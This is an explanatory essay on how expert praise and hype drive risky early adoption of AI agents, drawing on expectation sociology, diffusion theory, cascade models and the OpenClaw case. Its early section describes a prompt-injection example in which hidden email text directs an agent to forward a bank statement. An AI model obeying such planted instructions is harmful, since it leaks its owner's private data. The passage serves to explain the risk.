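# How public expectations about AI agents shape risky early adoption

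## What are expectations about a technology, and why do they matter for AI agents?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions on its own, such as sending email or running programs, rather than only answering questions. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of text-producing program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary software gives the model tools such as a web browser, a file system, account logins, and a place to write and run programs. The user states a goal, the model proposes a step, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it.

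Expectations about a technology are beliefs or public statements about what it can or will do, and people act on them now. Gartner ThinkCast's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI* (2026), a podcast from the market research firm Gartner, described agentic AI as probably the most hyped technology in business computing, but also as having real long-term potential. Both judgements are reasonable. By late 2026 the strongest agents, working alone or in large teams of agents, often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Yet Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports, from a survey of technology executives, that only 17 per cent of organisations have deployed any agents. So experts who publicly call agents impressive are usually right, but most of their audience has never run one.

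### Why early use is risky

Permissions are the files and accounts a user lets an agent access and the actions the user lets it take. They largely determine how bad a failure can get. An agent that can only read a calendar can leak appointments, but one with access to the mailbox, the browser's saved passwords and the command line can do nearly everything its owner could do at the keyboard. The same permissions also make the agent useful, because an agent with very few has to keep stopping to ask for approval, and people install agents to avoid those interruptions.

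Some actions also cannot be undone. A chatbot's wrong answer does little harm if the reader ignores it, but ignoring an agent's mistake does not reverse a payment or restore a deleted folder that had no backup. The agent may take twenty more steps based on the mistake before anyone checks.

Prompt injection is text hidden in a web page, email or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. Language models are vulnerable to it because the owner's request and the contents of a stranger's web page both reach the model as text, and the model has to determine which parts to follow. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The line is in white letters on a white background, so the owner can't see it, but the agent can read it. If the agent takes the line for a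 request and has permission to send mail, it forwards the statement. Developers train models to resist such tricks, and filters and approval steps help, but an attacker can keep rewording the message until something works.

Early users also have few recorded failures by which to judge an agent. Suppose an enthusiast has given a new agent fifty jobs without a disaster. If the jobs are alike and independent, and the true chance of a serious failure on each is *p*, the chance of fifty clean runs is (1 − *p*)^50, which stays above 5 per cent for every *p* up to about 6 per cent. Fifty clean runs are therefore compatible with a serious failure in about one job in seventeen. Even this calculation is generous, because attackers choose their targets. A month without attacks on an obscure program is little evidence that it will be safe once it is popular enough to be worth attacking.

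### From praise to harm

The worry is that expert praise can lead people to take risks with a new agent. If a respected engineer says publicly that an agent is remarkable, listeners may come to expect that it is capable and perhaps, without noticing the extra step, that it is safe. Some of them then adopt it sooner than they otherwise would have, grant it more permissions and check its work less, which may or may not lead to problems.

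Any of these links could be weak. The people who install an agent in its first week may have done so anyway, in which case the expert had little effect. A user can have very high hopes and still run the agent on a spare computer with a throwaway email account. Careless use also often causes no harm, which is presumably one reason it persists. Expectations affect both whether someone installs the agent and how closely they watch it afterwards, so even very high download figures don't show how carefully people use it.

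### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations is a body of research, mostly from the 1990s onwards, on how statements about the future affect what people do in the present. Nerlich (2017), writing for outsiders, quotes one of the field's founding articles, which calls expectations "performative". The field uses this word to mean that portraying a future in a certain way prompts actions, such as investment, that help bring it about. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) applies the approach to corporate writing about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of thinking). It lists investment, talent and legitimacy among the things a promise can attract, each of which makes the promise more likely to come true.

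*Promising technology* (van Lente, 1993) describes the best-known mechanism, in which promises turn into requirements. Van Lente argued that this happened in all three cases he studied: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology (filters that separate liquids and gases) and the international race for high-definition television. Membrane engineers at conferences wanted to know what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding, and each treated the others' efforts as proof that the field was real. One engineer told van Lente that membrane technology must be something to take into account if somebody from a university was now writing its history.

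The process runs in a cycle. For an office agent, it might start with a promise vague enough for almost anyone to like, such as that software will soon take over people's routine chores. Interested parties then turn the promise into specific requirements. Customers decide that a proper assistant must read the inbox, answer simple messages and book travel overnight without supervision. Investors want a working demonstration by spring, and a regulator may want a log of every action. A developer who ignores these requirements seems to have fallen behind. People then measure the results against the requirements and may find, for example, that the agent booked a flight for the wrong day. Its supporters respond by strengthening the promise, qualifying it ("works well under supervision") or dropping it. People will tolerate a gap between promise and performance for quite a while if they think the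 technology is heading in the right direction. Whatever version of the promise survives starts the next cycle.

Van Lente was writing about laboratories and firms, and people who install software at home are a different case. Still, the cycle helps show that "overnight, with nobody watching" is a requirement about permissions, because the agent must be able to act without asking. Once customers expect that autonomy, a developer who adds a confirmation step has made the product worse by the standard that the promise set. Expectations could therefore make the default settings less safe before any user has made a choice. A promise of a *safe* assistant, by contrast, would lead customers to ask for tests against prompt injection. So the content of the praise could matter for design, as well as its strength.

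Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, quote van Lente's summary that promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". In later work, van Lente writes of legitimacy, direction and coordination. Legitimacy makes it easier to justify trying something. An employee who wants to run an agent on the company network will persuade the security department more easily if a famous researcher has just called it the future. Direction narrows the search, so that developers and users choose the tool everyone is discussing over dozens of similar ones. Coordination means that strangers take up complementary roles because each expects the others to take part: some write plug-ins, others write guides, and hosting companies offer one-click installation. One-click installation may increase risk more than excitement does, because it removes the technical hurdle that used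 to keep less expert users out.

Expectations also exist at different levels. Hopes for a single product can change quickly, hopes for a whole field last longer, and broad ideas about what technology will do for society last longest. A warning about one agent might therefore ruin that agent's reputation without weakening the belief that everybody will soon need some kind of agent.

### Those who promise and those who select

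Researchers in this tradition distinguish the inventors, founders and vendors who make promises about a technology from the investors, customers and industry analysts who decide which promises deserve money or attention. It matters a good deal how critically the second group judges those promises. Some organisations, such as Gartner, which sells technology advice to companies, do both.

In June 2025 Gartner forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports that Gartner also accused vendors of "agent washing", or rebranding chatbots and assistants as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of firms claiming to sell agents actually did. Two months later Gartner (2025) predicted that up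 to 40 per cent of business applications would include task-specific agents by 2026, up from under 5 per cent.

Both forecasts could be right, because the June figure counts projects that companies start and then abandon, while the August figure counts software products that include an agent, even if few customers ever switch it on. But a manager who saw only the August forecast would have concluded that everyone else was about to have agents. Van Lente's membrane engineers treated similar news as a reason to hurry.

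Gartner's hype cycle is a curve that plots expectations about a technology over time. An event such as a product launch gets people talking (the "Innovation Trigger"). Use then grows while there is still, in Gartner's words, "more hype than proof" (the "Peak of Inflated Expectations"). Early adopters report poor performance and low returns (the "Trough of Disillusionment"). The technology then climbs a "Slope of Enlightenment" to a "Plateau of Productivity". In 2026 Gartner placed agentic AI at the peak.

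*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, part of Pollock and Williams's research on industry analysts, includes interviews with Jackie Fenn, the Gartner analyst who introduced the hype cycle in 1995. She remembered it as "an adopter beware type of message", although she also thought that companies that moved too late could face the more serious threat. Over time, Gartner began presenting hype as something clients could use, much as an investor times a purchase, and encouraged them to classify themselves as aggressive, moderate or conservative. Pollock and Williams call this "tamed" hype. Analysts question vendors in private briefings, sort their products into categories and rank them, so bold claims face some scrutiny before a buyer acts. "Wild" hype spreads through charisma and viral stories, with much less scrutiny. Pollock and Williams think tamed hype may be changing how companies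 decide, but concede that nobody has yet shown how much.

Someone installing a free agent at home gets very little of this taming, because no analyst has questioned the developer on their behalf. A post from a celebrated researcher, like those the OpenClaw agent drew in 2026, makes the promise and also appears to do the selecting, because readers take it as the verdict of a qualified person who has tried the agent. Usually no one has examined that verdict.

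Some researchers also doubt that the curve describes how hype behaves. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) rejects the single path and argues that hype can revive after it fades. In *Evolving Patterns of Governance of and By Expectations*, Konrad and Alvial Palavicino (2016) describe a "hype wave" around the carbon material graphene that travels through different settings. Brown and Michael raise a more basic objection, though they aimed it at the general story of early optimism followed by obstruction, not at Gartner. They argue that people infer that a technology is young from the high hopes around it, and then explain the high hopes by its youth. Placing agents at a "peak of inflated expectations" has the same problem, because it assumes that the expectations are inflated, which is what a cautious buyer wants to find out.

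### The certainty trough

If early users rely on experts, it matters which experts are likely to be sure of themselves. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie (1990) studied nuclear missile guidance through 140 interviews with technologists, military officers and defence officials. The idea of the certainty trough, which is unrelated to Gartner's Trough of Disillusionment, comes from that work. It describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from the making of the knowledge. Uncertainty is high among the people who build and test a system, because they have seen it go wrong and argued about what the tests meant. It is lower among committed users one step removed, who receive the finished result without the arguments. It rises again among outsiders, who may favour a rival technology or object on moral, economic or political grounds.

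Brown and Michael applied this to xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and a patients' representative about what they had once expected. In the early 1990s, one leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996. Researchers then overcame the first, violent form of organ rejection, but found further immune barriers behind it. A kidney surgeon blamed the optimism partly on a prominent scientist who had raised expectations to "an unrealistic level", and thought that a drug company "bought that thinking". A regulator recalled kidney patients' associations "pushing very hard" until they learned of the obstacles. These recollections illustrate most of the chain from expert to eager user.

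The interviewers also asked about stem cells, which were then the new hope. The same surgeon did not expect comparable obstacles, reasoning that putting a pig's kidney into a person is unnatural. A biotechnology researcher at the institute known for its cloning work expected stem cells to face the same obstacles. Brown and Michael interpreted this as an example of the trough: people close to primary research in biotechnology applied the lesson of one disappointment to the next technology, while people further from the new field treated it as a fresh case. This appealing interpretation rests on a few interviews, and the surgeon was not naive, having worked on the immunology of animal organs.

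Brown and Michael amended MacKenzie's picture in two ways. First, the trough narrows as problems come to light, so fewer people remain certain. Second, scientists' positions on the graph can change. A scientist seeking investment becomes, for that purpose, a user of their own research, and makes confident public claims about work that feels uncertain in the laboratory. Brown and Michael add that the rewards and losses fall on different people. Entrepreneurs gain at once from rising share values, while investors, patients and public bodies usually bear the losses if the promise fails later.

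Myanna Lahsen tested the certainty trough by interviewing and observing climate modellers. She found it difficult to tell producers from users, since many people in different places contribute to a climate model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. Working closely on a model teaches people about its problems, but it can also make them attached to it.

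### An AI researcher praises somebody else's agent

A well-known AI researcher who did not build a new agent and has no stake in it might try it for a weekend and post a delighted account. This person is as close as anyone to the research on language models in general, and knows about prompt injection, but is only an enthusiastic user of this particular agent. The researcher has not read the bug reports, doesn't know which safety checks the developers postponed, and is relying on perhaps fifty good experiences. For this product, the researcher is therefore in the trough of MacKenzie's graph.

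Readers probably don't see the researcher as an ordinary user. Most can't distinguish expertise about models from knowledge of one program that contains a model, so they may mistake a user's confidence for a builder's. If they do, they will give the praise more weight than the evidence warrants, even though the researcher is sincere and everything in the post is true.

Two things complicate this account. First, general expertise should help: a researcher who knows how models fail may routinely run the agent on an isolated machine. The danger is that the researcher's post omits this precaution, so readers copy the installation without it. Second, Lahsen's findings suggest that developers may not be the best judges of their own system's dangers. One company trains the model, another group writes the agent software, volunteers may write the plug-ins, and the owner sets the permissions, so nobody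 works closely with every part. An outside security specialist who attacks the assembled system for a week could easily understand its dangers better than its developers do.

The trough does at least yield a testable prediction. Experts should hedge more when writing about systems they built than about comparable systems built by others. But people also have commercial reasons to talk up their own products, so a fair comparison would need to include private or technical writing as well as public announcements.

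### Hype as resource and as distortion

Defenders of hype, meaning collective expectation that runs ahead of the evidence, point out that somebody has to fund, build and try a radical innovation before there is anything to measure, and that nobody would do so without some shared optimism. Scepticism can also be badly wrong. In the 1980s bankers dismissed forecasts that cash machines would transform their industry, but within a decade the machines had spread widely and prepared the way for online banking. In the case of AI agents, early users also produce the record of failures that later users need.

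Critics argue that expectations can distort how people see a technology. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) adopts the philosopher Placani's definition of AI hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and argues that enthusiastic endorsements help create hype rather than merely report on a product. It also objects to calling AI systems "agents" instead of "tools", because this makes it easier to treat failures as natural events and harder to say who is responsible. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, observe that promises can make a new technology look necessary. They would rather base hope on collective experimentation.

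Much of this disagreement is about whose gains and losses to count. Optimism can help a field as a whole while hurting some of the people who act on it. The defence of hype works best for investors, who can spread their money over many ventures and lose no more than they put in. Someone who gives an agent access to their only mailbox can't spread the risk this way. Developers and later users get most of the benefit of the experiment, while that person bears any loss, which may be much greater than the price of the software. The harm could also reach people who never agreed to take part, such as everyone whose messages are in that mailbox. Even if the optimism is right, "innovation needs hype" is a poor answer to someone asking whether to install a particular program this week.

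### What case studies cannot show about cause

Suppose a famous researcher praises an agent and installations jump the same week. The praise may have caused the jump, but a very good product or a clever publicity campaign could have led to both. Experts also tend to comment on software that is already growing quickly. Separating these explanations requires some idea of what would have happened without the praise.

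The sociology of expectations rarely shows what would have happened without a given expectation. Its evidence is mostly case studies, which are good at showing how an influence could work. Brown and Michael's surgeon remembered a company buying a scientist's vision, but his account can't show what the company would have done if the scientist had kept quiet. He also admitted to "being wise after the event". Brown and Michael recognised this problem and treated such memories partly as attempts to influence current arguments about which research deserves support.

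Another problem is selection bias. Researchers are drawn to technologies that became prominent, and promises that everybody ignored leave few documents and few people to interview. A collection of famous cases will therefore tend to make promises look more powerful than they are. The theory is also hard to disprove, because researchers can say that a promise helped to produce the future it described or, if that future never arrived, that the materials or the public resisted. To test the theory, a researcher would have to say in advance which promises should influence people and by how much.

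For AI agents, the largest gap in this literature is the behaviour of individual users. Studies follow firms, funders and laboratories as they decide what to develop or buy, but almost none examine whether a person who believes the promises made about an agent then gives it access to the whole disk, or stops reading its requests for approval. To find out, researchers would want records of who adopts a technology and when, and experiments that randomly assign users different descriptions of the same system and record what they check.

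## Who adopts a risky technology first, and who follows?

Diffusion research studies how a new product or practice spreads through a group and in what order people adopt it. It developed separately from the sociology of expectations. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, point out that diffusion models explain adoption by what people learn from earlier adopters, so they predict little before the first adoption. Hype models deal with what people believe before then. An expert's post about a new agent is relevant to both kinds of model because it is a report from an early user and, for readers who have never run an agent, also a forecast of what would happen if they did.

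### Five groups of adopters

The standard account comes from Everett Rogers, a communication researcher who began by studying farmers in Iowa. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) drew on a literature of more than 3,000 publications. When researchers plot how many people adopt an innovation in each period, the result is often close to a bell curve. Rogers divided adopters into five groups by cutting this curve at fixed distances from the average adoption date.

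| Group | Share of adopters | Typical character |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | Venturesome, with technical knowledge and enough money to survive a failure |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Respected locally; others consult them before deciding |
| Early majority | 34% | Deliberate; they adopt just before the average person |
| Late majority | 34% | Sceptical; they adopt under economic or social pressure |
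| Laggards | 16% | Traditional, and often too poor to risk a failure |

The share of people in each adopter category depends only on where the cutoffs are set, so it would be the same for seed corn and software. The descriptions of the categories have more evidence behind them. Across the studies that Rogers collected, earlier adopters tended to have more education, more money and higher social status than later ones, but they were not consistently younger. Money helps adopters absorb the loss when an innovation fails. As an exception, the anthropologist Frank Cancian proposed that while an innovation is still very uncertain, people a little below the middle of the local socioeconomic ranking may adopt before those a little above it, because they have less to lose. The evidence for this is mixed.

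Opinion leaders are people whose choices and advice others in a group tend to follow. Rogers found most of them among "early adopters", a term he used more narrowly than most people do, for those who adopt just after the innovators. Innovators may have little standing with their neighbours, since a farmer who tries everything is a poor guide to what is worth trying. Early adopters have reputations to protect, choose more carefully and tell others what they think. Promotion gets its greatest response while opinion leaders are adopting, usually when between 3 and 16 per cent of the group have adopted. Rogers thought adoption was probably impossible to stop once it had passed 20 or 25 per cent.

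In a farming village, then, a delay and a second opinion separate the most adventurous people from everyone else. A famous AI researcher who installs an agent in its first week may remove both. The researcher experiments like an innovator, with the skill and money to recover from a mishap, but has the audience of an opinion leader.

### What praise changes

Rogers held that the speed of adoption depends largely on how people perceive five attributes of an innovation:

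- relative advantage, or how much better it seems than what it would replace, including any prestige it brings
- compatibility with people's values, experience and needs
- complexity, or how hard it seems to understand and use
- trialability, or how easily people can experiment with it on a small scale
- observability, or how visible its results are to others

In the studies he reviewed, these attributes accounted for between 49 and 87 per cent of the variation in how fast innovations spread.

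Expert praise most obviously raises an agent's perceived relative advantage, but it can affect other attributes too. Screenshots of an agent clearing an inbox make its results visible, and a remark that setup took ten minutes makes it seem less complex. An office worker who thought agents were toys for programmers may decide they are compatible with a serious job. Praise does less for trialability, which depends on the price and the installer, unless it prompts other people to build easier installers.

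Safety is not one of the five attributes, so a reader could learn something about all five from an enthusiastic post and still not know what the agent does when it receives a hostile email. People can count expected losses as part of relative advantage, but only if they have some idea how large those losses are.

A trial without problems may mislead people about an agent's risks. Suppose an agent does serious damage in one job out of 500, and 10,000 people each give it twenty jobs over a weekend. Each person has a 0.998^20, or about 96 per cent, chance of avoiding damage, so about 9,600 people will have a clean trial and about 390 won't. But someone who keeps the agent and gives it ten jobs a day will run 3,650 jobs in a year, and has less than one chance in a thousand of avoiding serious damage. A weekend is long enough to learn how useful the agent is, because its usefulness shows on nearly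 every job, but much too short to learn how often it fails badly. Some of the 390 may not even know about the damage, since a stolen password, for example, can go unnoticed for months.

Something similar happened with the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which the drug company Parke-Davis introduced in 1949. Doctors could see within days whether it had cured an infection. The drug also caused a blood disorder that was often fatal but too rare for most doctors to see in their own practice. After the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and then the newspapers reported the drug's side effects in the summer of 1952, chloramphenicol's share of the American market for broad-spectrum antibiotics fell from 38 to 5 per cent in four months (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001, *Medical Innovation Revisited*).

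Followers may run even fewer tests of their own. Rogers noted that later adopters care less about trying an innovation because they treat their peers' experience as a trial by proxy, and that laggards move from a first try to full use faster than innovators do. Relying on somebody else's trial is reasonable if the conditions are alike, but it can do serious harm if they aren't, as in Rogers's account of infant formula. Advertisements in poor countries showed prosperous families with healthy babies, and bottle feeding rose from 5 per cent of babies to more than half in many of these countries. Formula was safe for families with clean water and enough money. Many of the families who copied them had neither, so they diluted the powder and mixed it with contaminated water, and babies died of diarrhoea. Conditions also differ between an agent on a researcher's spare machine and the same agent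 on an accountant's only laptop, though the stakes are usually lower than with infant formula.

### Giving up and refusing

Discontinuance means giving up a technology after adopting it. Rogers separated people who switch to something better from people who stop because they are disappointed. In a study of Ohio farmers, 14 per cent of the innovators and early adopters had discontinued innovations, compared with 40 per cent of the laggards. Rogers suggested that later adopters more often misuse an innovation or lack the money to make it work. In a Wisconsin study, about as many farmers gave up an innovation in a given year as took it up for the first time. The number of people who have ever installed an agent could therefore be a poor guide to how many still use it. Unlike a farmer who changes seed, someone who removes an agent may also need to revoke any account access they granted, which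 could otherwise stay open.

Rogers criticised his own field for a "pro-innovation bias", a tendency to assume that everyone should adopt an innovation, and quickly. Organisations that promoted innovations paid for much of the research. Researchers, like the sociologists of expectations, found successes easier to study than failures.

For his doctorate, Rogers interviewed 148 Iowa farmers in 1954. One had refused all the new agricultural chemicals because he said they killed earthworms and songbirds, and Rogers classed him as a laggard. Rogers later used this as an example of his own mistake. American regulators had banned one of the chemicals, the cattle hormone DES, as a danger to health, and the agriculture department had begun to advise farmers to use fewer chemicals. By then, Rogers wrote, the man looked like a "superinnovator" in organic farming. Similarly, a person who has not installed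 an AI agent may be timid or may understand the technology well, and adoption dates can't show which.

### Did the doctors copy one another?

The most famous evidence that contact with adopters makes people more likely to adopt something new comes from medicine. In the 1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name the colleagues they discussed medicine with or went to for advice. The researchers then used prescription records to find out when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Their book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard demonstration of this effect, which is called social contagion.

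Van den Bulte and Lilien examined the marketing that had also reached those doctors. Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every US doctor in the first year. It advertised heavily in medical journals, and its sales representatives seem to have visited everyone. One recalled, "We swamped them." When the original interviewers asked doctors what had first influenced them, 57 per cent credited sales representatives and 7 per cent credited colleagues.

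Van den Bulte and Lilien then added advertising to the analysis. For 121 of the doctors over 17 months, they modelled the chance that a doctor would start prescribing tetracycline in a given month. When they left advertising out, doctors with the most exposure to colleagues who had adopted had two to three times the odds of starting as doctors with none. When they included a running total of advertising pages in three medical magazines, giving older pages less weight, none of their four measures of contagion remained statistically significant.

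This is good evidence against strong contagion, but weaker evidence that advertising was the cause. The advertising figures varied by month but not by doctor, so anything else that grew over the same months might have fitted as well. The case for marketing therefore depends on the mailings, the sales visits and the doctors' own answers. Van den Bulte and Lilien also concede that their model, which does not separate hearing about a drug from deciding to use it, could miss a modest influence from colleagues. There is some sign of this influence in the interviews. Only 10 per cent of doctors named colleagues as their first source of information about tetracycline, but 28 per cent named them as their last source before adopting, more than named any other source.

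Other researchers also found a limited role for colleagues. Burt (1987) had already reanalysed the Illinois data in *Social Contagion and Innovation* and concluded that contagion was not the dominant factor. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a later study of doctors in Manhattan, reports that both marketing and contagion affected adoption, even after controls for time, individual salespeople and local markets. It estimates that the "social multiplier" of marketing is about 11 per cent. This is roughly the extra adoption that marketing produces indirectly, when the doctors it persuades influence others.

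Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower starts, each reacting to the rain rather than to the others. People who install an agent in the week that an expert praises it could likewise be reacting to that week's publicity rather than to the expert. To credit the expert's post, a researcher would need to know who had seen it, and whether they installed the agent sooner than similar people who were exposed to the same publicity but had not seen the post. That comparison would be much stronger evidence than a graph of total installations marked with the date of the post, but it would still be imperfect, because people who follow AI researchers are probably keener on agents to begin with.

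### How sensible copying can go wrong

An information cascade occurs when people, one after another, copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of the process in 1992. For example, people might decide in turn whether to install an agent that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a private test that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each can see what earlier people chose, but not their test results. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

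The first person follows their own test. The second does what the first did if their own test agrees, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both install the agent, the third person should install it too, even if their own test goes badly, because the two earlier choices together outweigh one test. Since the third person would have installed the agent whatever their test showed, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. Everyone from then on installs it. Two refusals start a run of refusals in the same way. If the first two people choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first.

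The chance that the first two both choose correctly is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. The chance that both choose wrongly is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they differ, and the process restarts with the next pair. The share of cascades that are wrong is 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent, only slightly below the 30 per cent error rate of one person relying on one test. If 101 people revealed their test results and took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Cascades do much worse than this because people copy earlier choices, which keeps most of the test results private.

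Now suppose the first person is an expert, and everyone knows that the expert's verdict on safety is right 90 per cent of the time. The odds that the expert is right are 9 to 1. If the second person's own test contradicts the expert, the odds fall only to about 4 to 1, so the second person still follows the expert, and so does everyone after that. The crowd is better off than before because it is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, even though the followers no longer use their own evidence.

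This depends on the expert having judged what the followers care about. Suppose the expert was judging whether the agent is interesting, and interesting agents are no more likely to be safe than dull ones. If followers read the expert's praise as a 90 per cent reliable verdict on safety, they will all install the agent, and half the time it will be unsafe. They would have done better to trust their own tests. In this model, following an expert beats having no leader only if the expert's verdict matches the truth about safety more than about 75 per cent of the time. An expert who judges how interesting an agent is could even be right about its safety less often than chance, since the wide access that makes an agent interesting may also make it dangerous.

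A cascade is fragile because it can involve a million people and still rest on very little evidence. Once the first two people have installed the agent, the odds that it is safe are about 3 to 1. The odds stay there however many others join, because later adopters add no information. If somebody then publishes a bad test result that is no more reliable than a private one, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, and the next person whose own test is bad will refuse. The cascade has broken because people are using their own evidence again. A cascade that began with a trusted expert is harder to break because it starts from odds of 9 to 1. Breaking it takes two such published results, or a contrary verdict from an equally reliable expert. The collapse of chloramphenicol after the warnings of 1952 looks like a break of this kind.

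Unlike the people in the model, real people read complaints and reviews as well as counting installations, which should make wrong cascades rarer. But they may also treat a million installations as a million separate pieces of evidence, when most of those users copied earlier ones. A warning would then have to be much stronger to change their minds.

### Who is most receptive to AI?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, whose results mostly showed that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. If earlier adopters tend to be educated and technically able, one might expect the opposite. Between 64 and 74 per cent of respondents did so in four surveys reported in the paper, and all 36 insurance executives asked would have aimed AI products at more knowledgeable customers.

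In one of these studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing. They then said how they would use such a tool for four assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to handing in its output unchanged. Students who answered ten more questions correctly rated their use about half a point lower on average. Higher ratings mean less checking as well as more use, so this is tentative evidence that the keenest users may also be the least careful, since the students only described what they would do.

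Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who can't see how a program without feelings could write a love poem is more likely to be awed by the poem, and awe makes people want to use the program. In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI thought it less capable and feared its effects on humanity more, yet were slightly more interested in using it. Praise might therefore attract people by inspiring awe, even if it doesn't raise their beliefs about what the system can do. But in the last of the seven studies, people who knew more about AI were keener than others to use it for tasks that did not seem to need distinctly human qualities. Such tasks might include sorting files but not answering a friend's email.

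Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the one study that asked about past use, a survey of 401 people recruited online. Tully and colleagues had averaged use across five kinds of AI tool. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced their overall result, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from image generators, design services, health apps and tools for scheduling or managing an inbox. The predicted chance of never having used one of these less common tools rose from 50 per cent for people with very low AI knowledge to 82 per cent for those with very high knowledge. For writing assistants it rose only from 27 to 35 per cent, and whether this difference was statistically significant depended on which other characteristics the analysis adjusted for. The clearest finding is therefore that people who knew less about AI were more likely to have tried the less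 common tools, though they may not have used them heavily. Inbox and scheduling tools are the closest of the five to an agent, but the reanalysis pooled them with the other less common tools.

Neither the original studies nor the reanalysis measured whether people would give an agent access to their accounts, and neither can show that learning about AI makes anyone more reluctant to do so. The results also fit the older picture of early adopters better than they first appear to. A new agent that runs from the command line will attract technically skilled people first. Once it is easy to install, people who know less about AI and are perhaps more awed by it can follow, and OpenClaw did reach the general public in China in 2026. Those later users may be the least able to choose sensible permissions.

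### Fashion among companies

Companies copy one another too, even though they have budgets, committees and security staff. The organisational researcher Eric Abrahamson used the term "management fashion" for a usually short-lived collective belief that a particular technique is at the forefront of good management. Consultants, business schools and the business press spread these beliefs. Managers want owners, staff and customers to see them as rational and up to date. When nobody can yet measure which technique works, a manager can give that impression by adopting whatever respected outsiders recommend. A technique's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is good, although a fashionable technique may still be a good one.

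Prestige seems to matter most where results are hard to measure. Rogers cites research which found that health organisations, once they had dealt with their immediate problems, adopted most new programmes and technologies for prestige. He also describes the spread of the CAT scanner, which builds detailed images from X-rays. American hospitals and clinics had 6 scanners in 1973 and 1,471 in 1980, and each cost more than half a million dollars. A congressional office concluded that the machines had spread without formal and detailed proof that they were safe and effective. Rogers treats this as a case of "overadoption", meaning adoption where experts would advise against it. CAT scans have since become routine, so the early buyers were right about the technology, even if some bought machines they didn't need.

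A company may also buy agents because it fears competitors that already have them, which gives the next company a reason to do the same. This resembles a cascade, except that a manager may join in without believing that the others know anything, because failing along with the whole industry is usually easier to explain to a board than failing alone.

Survey evidence from 2026 suggests that companies have deployed agents more slowly than the excitement would imply. If nearly all organisations eventually adopt them, Gartner's figure of 17 per cent would put companies just past Rogers's early adopters, but short of the 20 or 25 per cent after which he thought diffusion was probably unstoppable. The comparison is loose because an organisation may count as having deployed agents when a single team uses one.

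Evidence on what companies gain is also mixed. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, cites a survey published in August by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 80 per cent of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity but only 37 per cent said that it had contributed positively to their company's earnings. About one in five said that operating costs limited their use of AI. These answers concern AI in general, and many benefits may take time to appear in earnings. But they suggest how a technology could become fashionable long before anyone knows whether it is profitable, because employees who feel faster can sincerely recommend it to people at other firms.

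Deployment figures also leave out how much access companies give their agents. Voloshin, who runs a firm that sells AI integration, writes that businesses are connecting agents to email, customer records and internal messaging, then giving them instructions as vague as "improve our marketing". He gives no figures for how many do this.

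## What happened when experts praised the OpenClaw agent and then warned against it?

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can do routine jobs on a schedule. It became hugely popular in late January 2026, and within about a week several well-known AI experts had praised it, warned against it, or done both.

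The most famous praise came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. He was excited about Moltbook, a website where OpenClaw agents posted messages to one another, not OpenClaw itself. The same day, he advised people not to run OpenClaw.

### From weekend project to craze

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, wrote the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) traced its names through the project's records. It started on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and by 19 December its description had become "Personal AI Assistant". It went by Clawdbot for most of January, until Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised trademark concerns. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later.

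*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent attracted only modest attention in its first two months. It suggests that the agent then became popular because people with no programming knowledge could install it and talk to it in an app they already used. That may overstate how easy the agent was to install. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) was struck by how many people adopted it despite the trouble of setting it up.

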